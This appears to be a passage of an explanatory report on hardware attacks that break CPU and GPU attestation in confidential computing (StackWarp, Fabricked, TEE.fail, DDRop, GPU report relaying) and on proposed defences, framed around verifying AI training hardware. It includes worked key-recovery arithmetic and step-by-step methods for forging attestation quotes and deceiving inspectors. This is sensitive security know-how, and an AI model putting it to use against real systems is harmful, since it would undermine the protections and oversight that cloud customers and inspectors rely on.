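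The host doesn't have to read or write the VM's memory for this. It does need precise timing, which it gets by interrupting the VM after every instruction. In 100 trials on an EPYC 9124, 92 produced a shift at the intended instruction, and none crashed the VM or the host. The researchers then attacked four kinds of software:

| Target | Effect | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signing library | A faulty signature revealed the private key | 49 of 100 |
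| OpenSSH, for remote login | The server accepted a login without the password | 7 of 10 |
| sudo, for administrator commands | An ordinary user gained root access | 16 of 20 |
| Linux kernel | The kernel ran code of the attacker's choice | 10 of 10 |

An RSA private key consists essentially of two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product N is public. To save time, the library computes each signature in two halves, one for each prime. If a shift spoils only the half for p, the correct signature S and the faulty one F still leave the same remainder when divided by q, and

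q = gcd(S − F, N),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55. If S is 27 and F is 16, their difference is 11, and gcd(11, 55) = 11 reveals q. The attacker needs the VM to sign the same message twice. If the host obtained the private key behind the VM's certificate, it could impersonate the VM, even though the attestation report contains the certificate's hash.

The login and sudo attacks took at most 8 seconds per attempt, and the host could repeat them until they worked. Together they would give the host root access to a VM that allows password logins. An image without remote login would block this route. The kernel result is weaker evidence, because the researchers obtained it on a laptop processor that they list as lacking SEV support. The test also started from an ordinary program already inside the VM, and it only halted the kernel.

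The researchers found the synchronisation bug in all eight processors they tested, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003 to 9005 series as affected and the 7001 and 7002 series as unaffected, although the researchers list the EPYC 7252, a 7002-series processor, as exploitable. AMD is probably counting only processors with SEV-SNP, since the two older series support only its predecessors. The researchers found no equivalent effect on an Intel processor with TDX.

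On 14 July 2025, AMD fixed the flaw with an update to the CPU's microcode (its low-level internal code). Operators can load the update without a restart. Turning SMT off also stops the attack. SEV-SNP has an option that keeps the neighbouring thread idle while a VM runs, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. The researchers could not test this option because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it.

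AMD rates StackWarp's severity at 3.2 out of 10 on one scale and 4.6 on a newer one, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. This should not reassure confidential-VM customers, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect them from a malicious host administrator. AMD also scored the attack as causing no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers recovered a private key.

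| | Fabricked | StackWarp |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Hypervisor |
| When the attack begins | While the host switches on SEV-SNP | While the VM runs |
| Measurement in the report | Can be false | Correct for the VM at launch |
| Access to the VM | Direct reading and writing of its memory | Control through altered execution |
| Depends on SMT | No | Yes |

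### What happens to an attached GPU

Neither team tested its attack with a GPU, so the consequences for an H100 are inferred. Since the VM holds the GPU driver and the session keys, whoever controls the VM can decide what the GPU runs.

With Fabricked, as with BadAML, the host could read the session keys or change the driver in the VM's memory. The GPU's firewall would still block direct access to its memory, but the altered driver could make the GPU copy a model's weights back to the VM, where the host could read them. The driver could also start a different GPU program or return false results.

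The host could also start the VM with an altered driver. Normally dm-verity would expose this, but with Fabricked the host could replace the changed measurement with the expected one.

StackWarp would take longer, because the host would first have to gain root access or control of the VM's kernel. The host would then have to change the driver in memory, since reloading the driver in confidential mode requires a GPU reset.

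In each case the H100's own attestation report would probably pass. It would also be accurate, because the GPU would still be running genuine firmware in confidential mode.

A cloud customer faces these attacks only if the provider is malicious or an intruder has taken over its hypervisor, and Fabricked also requires control of the motherboard's firmware. An inspector is in a worse position because the owner of the machine normally controls both the hypervisor and the firmware. If the inspector and the owner had agreed on a VM that logs GPU use, the owner could start a modified copy that leaves some jobs out of the log and use Fabricked to make it look like the agreed version.

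### Recognising a repaired host

AMD's attestation report includes version numbers for the CPU's security firmware and microcode, so a relying party can require a version that contains the fixes. AMD writes the minimums in hexadecimal. In decimal they are:

| EPYC series | Firmware version, for Fabricked | Microcode version, for StackWarp |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 | 29, and a separate mitigation bit | 222 or 71, depending on the model |
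| 8004 | 28 | None listed |
| 9004 | 28 | 86, 81 or 27, depending on the model |
| 9005 | 5 | 81 or 78, depending on the model |

The microcode numbers are the last two hexadecimal digits of the full version. The server in the Fabricked experiments had microcode ending in 16, or 22 in decimal. AMD's minimum for that processor is 81, so a relying party that checked for StackWarp would have rejected this server before anyone knew about Fabricked.

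An unpatched host can still produce a report with a valid signature, the right nonce and the expected measurement. Only a lower version number would distinguish it from a patched host's report, so a relying party that hasn't set a minimum version would accept it.

Schlüter and colleagues forged the VM's measurement but did not show that they could change the platform's version number. An attacker who could run code on the security processor might be able to falsify that number too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that lets an attacker with physical access run such code. AMD marks the fix with a "Platform Info" bit instead of a version number.

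AMD published its StackWarp bulletin on 15 January 2026, six months after the microcode update, but did not add the minimum versions for attestation until 27 February. For those 43 days, relying parties could not learn from the bulletin which versions to require.

Some hosts also receive fixes late. Debian's *CVE-2025-29943* still lists the microcode packages in two released versions of the Linux distribution as vulnerable, while a later version has the fix in a package dated September 2026. Server owners can get the same fix through a firmware update from the manufacturer, but they decide when to install it.

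Updating the host does not repair a VM that an attacker has already taken over. If an operator loads the StackWarp fix without a restart, altered code can stay in the VM's memory. The relying party should therefore require a new VM, started after the update, and replace any keys that the old one held. These steps do not make earlier evidence reliable for an inspector. If the owner ran vulnerable firmware from January to March, a good report in April does not show that the logs from those months are true.

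The required versions also keep rising. The ETH Zurich researchers behind Fabricked publish their attacks on a site called XCA. Among these attacks, *BreakFAST* (2026) describes another way to misuse the security processor through the Infinity Fabric, and *Staleus* (2026) gives the host full access to a VM that has passed attestation. *Mior* (2026) uses Fabricked's method again, but diverts the security processor's traffic to a device the attacker controls. The device can stand in for memory, so the initialisation checks pass even though the protections are again missing, and the host can forge reports.

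*SKYFALL* describes a different kind of attack, which leaks data from a running VM through traces left in the CPU's cache. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD lists security firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. When the attacks became public in November, AMD still planned to send server makers the full platform firmware for Skyfall that month and for Mior in December. A relying party that required the new versions immediately might have had to reject many honest servers still waiting for an update. Until it required them, it could not rule out that a report from an AMD server had been forged using Mior.

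## TEE.fail and other cheap memory-bus attacks on CPU attestation

AMD can fix Fabricked and StackWarp with new firmware or microcode. The attacks below exploit how Intel and AMD server CPUs encrypt memory, which no update can change on CPUs already in use. They also require physical access, because the attacker must place an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. The interposer can then observe or alter traffic on the memory bus, the wires between the memory and the CPU.

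Such attacks used to look expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who watches the bus to learn which addresses a protected program uses. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, cite that paper in putting the equipment cost at about $170,000. They built their own setup from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and stole a key that Intel's attestation depends on.

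### Recognising data without decrypting it

The CPUs encrypt memory deterministically. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the CPU produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted form) both times:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data).

Suppose a program in a confidential VM writes five secret digits, each from 0 to 3, to address 100. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Write | Secret digit | Ciphertext, deterministic encryption | Ciphertext, encryption with a counter |
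|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 38 |
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 05 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 | 92 |
| 5 | 2 | 71 | 60 |

With deterministic encryption, an observer on the bus can tell that the first, third and fifth digits of the secret are equal. If the observer can also make the program write known digits to address 100, they can build a dictionary in which 16 stands for 0, 83 for 1, 71 for 2 and 48 for 3. They can then read the secret as 2, 0, 2, 3, 2 without learning the encryption key.

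The dictionary works only when there are few possible values. A block of encrypted memory holds 16 bytes, which allows 2¹²⁸ values, so nobody could build a dictionary of every random key. But a program that uses a random key often breaks it into small pieces, each with only a few possible values.

The last column shows a remedy. The CPU includes a counter that goes up with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data).

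Equal digits now produce different ciphertexts, and a dictionary is useless.

### Why server CPUs lack the stronger protection

Intel once sold chips with stronger protection. Its older technology, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), protects a single program, or enclave, instead of a whole VM. On laptops and desktops, SGX encrypted memory non-deterministically and detected both altered data and replay, in which an attacker replaces a newer ciphertext with an old one.

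This protection is hard to extend to a large memory. The CPU needs each block's counter to decrypt the block, and there are too many counters to keep inside the chip. If the CPU stores them in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old counter with the old data. An integrity tag doesn't prevent this, because the old tag still matches the old data.

The CPU can arrange the counters in a tree, as dm-verity does with the hashes of a disk, and keep the root inside the chip. The disk is read-only, so its tree never changes, but every write to memory changes a counter and the values above it.

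Suppose each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag. The extra data then takes up

16 / 64 = 25%

of the size of the protected memory, before counting the rest of the tree. That is 128 MB for 512 MB of memory, but 256 GB for 1 TB. The CPU also has to fetch and check this data, which slows programs down.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. AMD's SEV-SNP also lacks protection against replay on the memory bus. Intel's decision made sense for servers in a guarded data centre, where the operator is supposed to keep attackers away from the hardware, but it makes less sense when the operator is the suspected attacker.

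### How TEE.fail took Intel's certification key

Earlier attacks of this kind worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Chuang and colleagues attacked DDR5, the type in current servers, including those with Intel's TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

The interposer only observes traffic, but the attacker must also control the host's operating system. TDX and SGX need at least eight memory modules with sixteen channels between them, and the interposer can observe only one channel. The researchers therefore modified the kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also had to force the CPU to send the data to memory, because it normally keeps recently used data in an on-chip cache.

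Their target was the enclave that certifies the signing keys for both SGX and TDX. The chain of trust behind a quote is roughly

Intel's root key → machine's certification key → attestation key → quote,

where each key vouches for the next. The quoting enclave holds the attestation key. The certification key is the one that, according to CENSUS, Intel can derive itself.

In TEE.fail, the attacker recovers the certification key by observing the enclave as it makes a signature. Each signature needs a new secret number, k. The enclave processes k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a small table. The attacker identifies those bits by comparing the selected entry's ciphertext with a dictionary of the possible ciphertexts.

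Say k has six bits, and the observer recognises the entries for 01, 10 and 11. Then k is 011011 in binary, or 27. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = z + r × d (mod n),

where z comes from the signed message, n is a public constant, and d is the private key. "Mod n" means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by n.

With made-up values n = 97, z = 20, r = 5 and s = 53, the left side is 53 × 27 = 1,431, which leaves a remainder of 73 when divided by 97. Subtracting 20 shows that 5 × d must leave a remainder of 53, so d = 30, because 5 × 30 = 150 = 97 + 53. Chuang and colleagues report needing to observe only one signing operation.

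It is less clear how long the attack takes. A press account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) calls it a "three-minute attack". Chuang and colleagues give no time in their summary of the work, and one signing operation is little guide to how long it takes to install the interposer and prepare the operating system. The three minutes may cover only the last stage. The duration matters little to an inspector, because an owner can take as long as they like.

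### What a forged quote would look like

Whoever has the certification key can create a new attestation key, certify it and sign any quote with it. The software behind the quote can run without TDX, on any computer. A relying party that made the usual checks would get these results:

| Check | Result for a forged quote |
|---|---|
| Do the certificates lead back to Intel? | Yes, because the stolen certification key is genuine |
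| Is the nonce the right one? | Yes, because the forger signs after receiving it |
| Do the measurements match the reference values? | Yes, because the forger copies the expected ones |
| Does the machine have the latest security updates? | Yes, if the key came from a machine that did |
| Has Intel revoked the key? | Not unless Intel has learned of the theft |

The fourth row shows the main difference from the software attacks on AMD. Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's term for a platform with all required updates. A relying party can reject an unpatched AMD server by setting a minimum version, but the same policy would accept quotes signed with this key.

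An owner could also buy a spare server, extract its key in private, and use that key to sign quotes for all their other machines. Tamper-evident seals on the inspected servers wouldn't prevent this, but a list of approved CPUs or a check on their location might reveal that the certificate belongs to a different CPU.

The researchers tried the stolen key on two real services, BuilderNet and dstack. BuilderNet helps assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. With the key, a malicious operator could read BuilderNet's secret settings and profit by trading ahead of its users. Dstack is the Phala network's software for running applications in TDX. There, the key also helped the researchers pass Nvidia's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer.

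Users of BuilderNet and dstack are in a position closer to an inspector's than ordinary cloud customers are, because they rely on TEEs (trusted execution environments, such as SGX and TDX) to avoid having to trust the machine's operator. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain services let anyone with a valid quote join from anywhere. A treaty that accepted quotes from an owner's own data centre would have the same problem.

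Better protection for the certification key would solve only part of this problem. In a test on Secret, a blockchain network that runs programs on encrypted data inside SGX, the researchers took a private key directly from the network's own enclave, without using the certification key. With that private key, they could obtain a master key shared by all the network's validating machines and read data from the whole network.

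### The result on AMD's Zen 5

Chuang and colleagues also tested AMD's Zen 5 server processors, which have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential VM's encrypted memory. AMD added it after attacks in which a malicious hypervisor compared ciphertexts. The feature controls what software on the CPU can read, so it has no effect on an interposer between the CPU and the memory.

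The researchers used the interposer to recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. The library's code was "constant-time", meaning its running time and pattern of memory accesses don't depend on the key. This protects the key from attackers who can observe only timing and access patterns, but not from one who can recognise the values being read or written.

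This result is more limited than the one on Intel. The researchers extracted a program's key from the VM, but they do not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD's separate security processor signs those reports, while Intel's signing enclaves run on the main CPU and use the same memory as other programs. The AMD attack could still be serious for a customer, because a host that stole the key behind the VM's certificate could impersonate the VM, as with StackWarp.

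### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail extends WireTap, an earlier attack on DDR4 by some of the same researchers. WireTap stole the quoting enclave's attestation key, which is one step further down Intel's chain of trust. Another DDR4 attack, Battering RAM, appeared at about the same time. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), described WireTap as mainly a threat to confidentiality and Battering RAM as mainly a threat to integrity.

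The table uses "passive" for an interposer that only observes and "active" for one that changes what reaches the memory.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | Type | Targets | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Passive | Intel SGX | Forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Active | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and writing SGX-protected memory |
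| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Passive | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged SGX and TDX quotes |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Active | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of TDX VMs and false measurements in quotes |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM. The DDRop figure is for one interposer from a batch of ten and excludes labour and development costs.

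Battering RAM redirects memory addresses. Suppose the CPU writes a new value to address 500, but the interposer sends it to address 900, so address 500 keeps its old ciphertext. If the interposer later stops redirecting, the CPU reads the old ciphertext from address 500 and decrypts it correctly, because the CPU encrypted it for that address.

The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the start-up checks. Its makers write on their website that it later "turns malicious" at the flip of a switch (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). This is a hardware time-of-check to time-of-use gap. KU Leuven (2025), where part of the team works, says the attack leaves no trace.

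DDR5 encodes its commands differently, which makes redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to bring back old data. Its interposer makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and blocks the error signal to the CPU. If address 500 contains an encrypted 7 and the CPU tries to replace it with 0, the 7 stays, and the CPU later reads it as the current value.

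DDRop uses this to attack TDX's page tables. The host supplies a page of memory for a new table, and the TDX module, which the host doesn't control, first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps whatever the attacker put there beforehand, and the CPU accepts that as the table. The attacker's own VM can then reach any address in the server's memory, much as GPUBreach's program could on a graphics card.

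De Meulemeester and colleagues used the attack to switch a victim's VM into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form, and then restore the original setting. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success, as in Fabricked. The victim's attestation didn't change. The researchers also started their own VM and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted VM. The TDX module then produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

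The false measurement alone would defeat a check of the whole boot chain, because altered firmware running under a trusted MRTD could enter any values in the later registers.

As with Fabricked, an owner could pass off a modified logging VM as the agreed one. The quote would come from the right CPU, so a list of approved CPUs wouldn't reveal the fraud. The owner wouldn't need a stolen key, because the CPU itself would sign the false measurement.

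The researchers behind DDRop claim it is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

DDRop should also be harder to notice. TEE.fail's setup used bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at the memory's normal speed on a small board that someone can install in minutes. After installation, the attacker does everything through software. The researchers suggest that the installer might be a technician, someone in the supply chain, or a person acting under a government order. They also released the board's design and firmware.

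### Intel's and AMD's position

Intel and AMD don't dispute that these attacks work, but say that their products aren't supposed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. In its announcement on TEE.fail, Intel says that the research does not change this position, which it had already stated after WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, and refers to the list of excluded attacks in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

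The vendors' position is consistent, since they had excluded such attacks before anyone demonstrated these. It is also reasonable for many cloud customers, because a large provider controls who enters its data centres and a dishonest technician would still need control of the host's software.

But De Meulemeester and colleagues object that the vendors also promote these technologies as protection from the cloud provider, which owns the servers. A customer can resolve the conflict by trusting the provider to guard its hardware while distrusting its software administrators. An inspector can't make that distinction, because the same owner employs the guards and the administrators.

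An Nvidia white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, published in August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, includes protection against interposers on DDR memory among the aims of the combined CPU and GPU system. On an H100 server, the CPU's memory encryption has to provide that protection, but CPU makers say they don't promise it.

Nvidia could defend the claim in a narrow sense, because encryption does stop an attacker from reading data directly with a probe on the bus, and the white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks. But it is hard to call DDRop sophisticated now that its designers have published the plans for its $159 board. Developing the attack took considerable expertise, though copying it should take much less. A relying party should not treat the white paper's aim as evidence that a current Intel or AMD server can withstand an interposer.

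### Prospects for a fix

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in its current CPUs. They expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the weakness.

TDX normally runs in a mode called logical integrity, but some Xeons offer a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which can detect some tampering with encrypted data. It would have prevented DDRop from altering another VM's memory, because each VM has a different encryption key. It doesn't stop attackers from changing data that belongs to their own VM, so they can still falsify its launch measurement. For an inspector, the false measurement is the more dangerous attack, because the owner has a strong motive to start their own VM and misrepresent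 it.

New CPUs could keep the certification key and all intermediate values inside the chip, rather than in ordinary memory, while making a signature. TEE.fail's observer would then have nothing to compare. This would protect attestation keys from a passive interposer, but customers' VMs would still keep their own secrets in ordinary memory, as the Secret and OpenSSL results show.

Programmers could also hide repeated values by combining each sensitive number with a new random number before writing it to memory. They would have to do this in every program that handles secrets, and it would not prevent DDRop, which doesn't depend on recognising any data.

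On client chips, SGX used encryption that changed at every write and checked that each block was current. A complete repair would bring back both features and make them work across a terabyte or more of memory without slowing the server too much. Chuang and colleagues say this needs further research. Even if Intel and AMD found a good design soon, it would protect only new CPUs, and a rule about AI training would have to deal with existing servers for years.

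### Memory inside the GPU package

These attacks do not carry over directly to the H100's own memory. The CPU's memory modules sit in slots, and a technician can remove one, insert an interposer and put the module back. The H100's HBM is inside the same sealed package as the processor, and the wires between them run through a thin layer of silicon. (Chip designers call that layer an interposer too, but it is a normal part of the package.)

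An attacker would have to open the package and reach those wires without destroying them. A single HBM stack also has 1,024 data wires, compared with 64 on a typical DDR5 module, not counting those for error correction. None of the four teams attempted such an attack.

The H100's protection comes more from its packaging than from cryptography. The H100 does not appear to encrypt its HBM, so an attacker who reached the wires might read model weights without a ciphertext dictionary. A well-equipped laboratory, such as a state laboratory, might eventually manage this.

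TEE.fail's method of stealing a key would also be difficult to repeat on the GPU. Nvidia doesn't say whether the signing processor writes any intermediate values to HBM, but if it does, an observer would face the same packaging problem.

An attacker who wants to control the GPU has an easier target in the server's ordinary memory, where the confidential VM keeps the GPU driver and the session keys. TEE.fail's dictionary wouldn't reveal those keys directly, because they are random, but careless handling of the keys might expose them. On an Intel server in the default mode, an attacker could use DDRop to put the VM into debug mode and copy the keys, with the same consequences for the GPU as in Fabricked.

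## A valid GPU report presented from another machine

An operator who forges a CPU quote still has to pass the GPU check. None of the cheap interposer attacks steals the key that signs an H100's reports, but Chuang and colleagues didn't need it. In TEE.fail, they presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

They did this with two applications that rely on Phala's dstack software. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which are documents containing code that a user can run on a remote machine. The other is a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any hardware protection. A real operator could have read every prompt, while a user who checked the evidence saw an up-to-date Intel platform and a genuine GPU in confidential mode.

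The attack works because Nvidia's reports are not bound to the virtual machine that uses the GPU, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025).

### How the borrowed report passes

Suppose an operator owns two servers. Server A has an H100 in confidential mode. Server B has no protection, so the operator can read everything on it. The operator also has a certification key stolen from an Intel CPU. A client connects to B, expecting a confidential VM with an H100.

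1. The client sends B the nonce 5831.
2. B forwards the nonce to A, where software requests a report from the H100.
3. The H100 signs a report containing 5831, and A sends it to B.
4. The operator forges a quote with the expected measurements, the same nonce, and a hash of B's certificate.
5. The client verifies both documents, opens an encrypted connection to B, and sends its data.

Every signature is valid and fresh. The H100 has the firmware and settings listed in its report, but it never receives the client's data. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because B can forward it to A in a few milliseconds.

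The client wrongly assumes that the GPU that signed the report is the one doing the work. The report shows only that a genuine chip, with known firmware and in confidential mode, signed a particular nonce. On server A, the GPU and its driver share session keys, so an honest driver can tell that its commands reach that GPU. The client doesn't have those keys and can't observe the session, so it relies on the driver to request the report from the right GPU. It trusts the driver because the CPU's quote covers the VM image that contains the driver. If the quote is forged, there may be no such driver, and the client has no other evidence that the GPU is attached to the machine it is communicating with.

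The GPU's remote attestation therefore depends on the CPU's for almost everything a client wants to know about a computation. Without a reliable quote from the CPU, the GPU's report is still useful for an inventory of chips, but it doesn't show which machine did the work, which driver controlled the GPU, or whether the data stayed encrypted.

One GPU can also supply reports for many false servers. A relying party that saw all the reports could notice the repeated GPU identity, but customers who didn't compare their reports would probably miss it.

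### Combining the two reports

Some systems put the GPU's report inside the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one that embeds Nvidia's report and details of the machine in the TDX quote's REPORTDATA field, presumably as a hash, since the field has only 64 bytes. The paper calls the result "a single cryptographic proof".

Including the hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's signed quote prevents anyone from swapping the report afterward, because the hash would no longer match. But the quote shows only that software in the VM had a copy of the report. If the quote is genuine and the software is the expected version, this is good evidence that the report came from the VM's own GPU, since the expected software requests it from there. Someone who can forge a quote can include the hash of a report from another machine.

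Intel's combined attestation service doesn't solve the problem either. Its client software collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately, and Intel's signature over both sets of findings doesn't show that they came from the same server.

Nvidia's newer GPUs don't appear to have changed this. Asad and Grunseid describe a Blackwell server with Intel's TDX, where the relying party still checks both a quote for the VM and a separate Nvidia report.

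Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO should tie the GPU more closely to the VM inside the server, but it is unclear whether either will also identify the attached GPU in the CPU's report to a remote party. Even if the report did identify it, someone with the CPU's certification key could forge one naming whichever GPU they had borrowed.

A stronger design would also have the GPU sign the identity of the CPU it is working with. In the example, the H100's report would then identify A's CPU, and the client would reject the report if the forged quote was signed with a different CPU's key. The operator would therefore have to steal a key from a server with a suitable GPU. If they stole the key from A's own CPU, both reports would correctly identify server A, even though the work still took place on B.

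### Data Center Execution Assurance

The proposed fixes try to establish that the CPU is somewhere an attacker can't tamper with it. Flashbots, a company that works on confidential computing for blockchains, calls the problem the "physical-access gap", because the CPU's attestation gives no evidence that anyone controls access to the server.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from the cloud provider's TPM. The stronger version is for a customer who rents a whole server and may run malicious software on it. The provider certifies the server's physical TPM, and the check then works as follows:

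1. When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, a program that provides TPM functions to a VM. The physical TPM stores the results in its registers.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers contain the approved values.
3. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
4. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX quote.
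5. The verifier checks the nonces, signatures and hash, then compares the start-up measurements in the TPM evidence with those in the quote.

Comparing measurements can't identify the machine, because two servers with the same firmware, kernel and hypervisor have the same values. The provider's certificate identifies the TPM, and the hash in the quote is supposed to tie that TPM to the VM.

The main attack that Rezabek and colleagues consider is a relay, in which the attacker runs the VM on one machine and forwards the TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud. The other five attacks are mostly ways to prepare or hide the relay.

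| Attack | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Relay TPM requests to another machine | The nonces, and the hash of the local virtual TPM's key in the quote |
| Forge a TPM report or its register values | The key works only with the approved host software |
| Conceal a mismatch between the two sets of measurements | The verifier compares them |
| Intercept messages between the VM and the TPM | The signatures reveal any alteration |
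| Substitute another machine's key or certificate | The hash in the quote and the provider's certificate |
| Run an altered virtual TPM | Its measurement changes, so it can't use the key |

The researchers tested the components on Google Cloud and on a local server, repeating each operation 500 times. The physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds to produce its report, and the virtual one about 0.3 seconds. A TDX quote took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud, and comparing the measurements took 0.2 seconds. With the virtual TPM, the total is

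0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.55 seconds,

which the paper rounds to 0.6. On the local server the quote alone took 1.1 seconds, so a check there with a physical TPM might take nearly two seconds. Even that would be a negligible cost for an hourly check.

DCEA needs more from a provider than TDX, and when the paper appeared, only Google Cloud offered everything required for both versions. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the run-time measurement registers that the comparison uses, so the design doesn't currently work on AMD servers.

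The relying party must trust both the TPM's maker and the provider, which issues the certificates and guards the building. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. They acknowledge that in the weaker version, for ordinary rented VMs, the link depends on the provider operating honestly, because the provider also runs the virtual TPM.

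They also assume that nobody can forge a hardware signature, and their mathematical proof depends on this. This is awkward because they cite TEE.fail as a reason for the design. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could rent an honest server from the provider, obtain genuine TPM evidence from it, and forge a quote containing the hash of that server's virtual TPM key. The attacker could also copy the matching start-up measurements. The client would then wrongly believe that a VM on the attacker's premises was in the provider's data centre.

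A verifier could catch this forgery by checking which CPU the key came from, because each quote's certificate contains a CPU identifier. The provider would have to publish which CPU belongs with which TPM. Rezabek and colleagues discuss lists of CPU identifiers, but the verification steps they set out don't include this comparison. They also suggest comparing the measurements inside the VM and releasing only a yes or no. This would keep details about the server private, but a yes would be meaningless if the quote were forged.

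### Proof of Cloud

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that hardware is in an identifiable provider's facility. The Proof of Cloud Alliance uses the same name for a list that pairs the CPU identifiers of known machines with verified locations. Several independent organisations maintain the list. A relying party reads the identifier from the quote's certificate and checks whether it is on the list.

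Sakurai (2026) reports in *TEE Anchor* that adding a machine requires a majority vote. The Alliance's methods for checking a location include tamper-evident radio tags and member visits. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes three levels of assurance. At the first level, people witness that a provider controls the machine. The second adds DCEA, and the third adds continuous monitoring. When the post appeared, only the first level was in operation, and the public couldn't yet search the list.

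A list of this kind protects the relying party against keys stolen from CPUs that aren't on it. The certificate for an Intel certification key contains the identifier of the CPU the key came from, and a thief can't change that identifier without invalidating Intel's signature. Suppose the list contains CPUs 11, 25 and 42. An attacker who steals the key from CPU 63 can forge quotes only in the name of CPU 63, and the relying party will reject them. But an attacker who steals the key from CPU 25 can run the client's work on any machine and claim that it ran on CPU 25.

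So the value of the list depends on whether anyone can tamper with the listed machines. A dstack user raised this problem in an online discussion of the project, describing a Phala video about TEE.fail in which one participant was surprised to learn that hardware in his garage was on the approved list. He could have tampered with it without users knowing. The dstack user suspected that the machine was on the list because its owner was a trusted, long-standing provider of computing power.

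The same user objected that an attacker could copy a CPU identifier from legitimate hardware and use it on a compromised system. He said he had sent this objection to the project that maintains the checking software and had received no response after a week. The objection is only partly right, because the attacker also needs a key from that CPU. But the owner of a machine in a garage has the time and privacy to extract one, which makes the first objection more serious. The account of the garage machine is second-hand and concerns a single case, but it shows how a list of trusted people can be mistaken for a list of secure places.

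A relying party has to trust the Alliance's members to visit machines, vote honestly and remove entries promptly. An operator could cheat by getting a private machine onto the list, or by moving or opening a machine after the visit. A visit establishes only where a CPU was on one day, which leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The third level is meant to reduce this gap, but it was not yet in use.

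### Platform Ownership Endorsement

With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a machine's owner collects an identifier from each CPU and signs a statement that the CPU is theirs. A relying party compares the identifier in the statement with the one in the quote's certificate. It accepts the quote if the two match and it trusts the owner to guard its own servers.

POE lets a machine's owner recover from a stolen key. According to the Ritual post, resetting the machine to factory settings gives it a new identifier, so earlier endorsements no longer apply. If the owner then endorses only the new identifier, quotes forged under the old one fail. The reset doesn't help if someone steals the new key.

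The Ritual post described POE as a specification whose tools Intel hadn't released. By September 2026, Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping POE with DCAP, Intel's software for producing and checking quotes. POE still covers only Intel's SGX and TDX. AMD's nearest equivalent lets a registered cloud provider's CPUs sign reports with a key specific to that provider, and Sakurai finds little sign in AMD's documentation that other organisations can use it.

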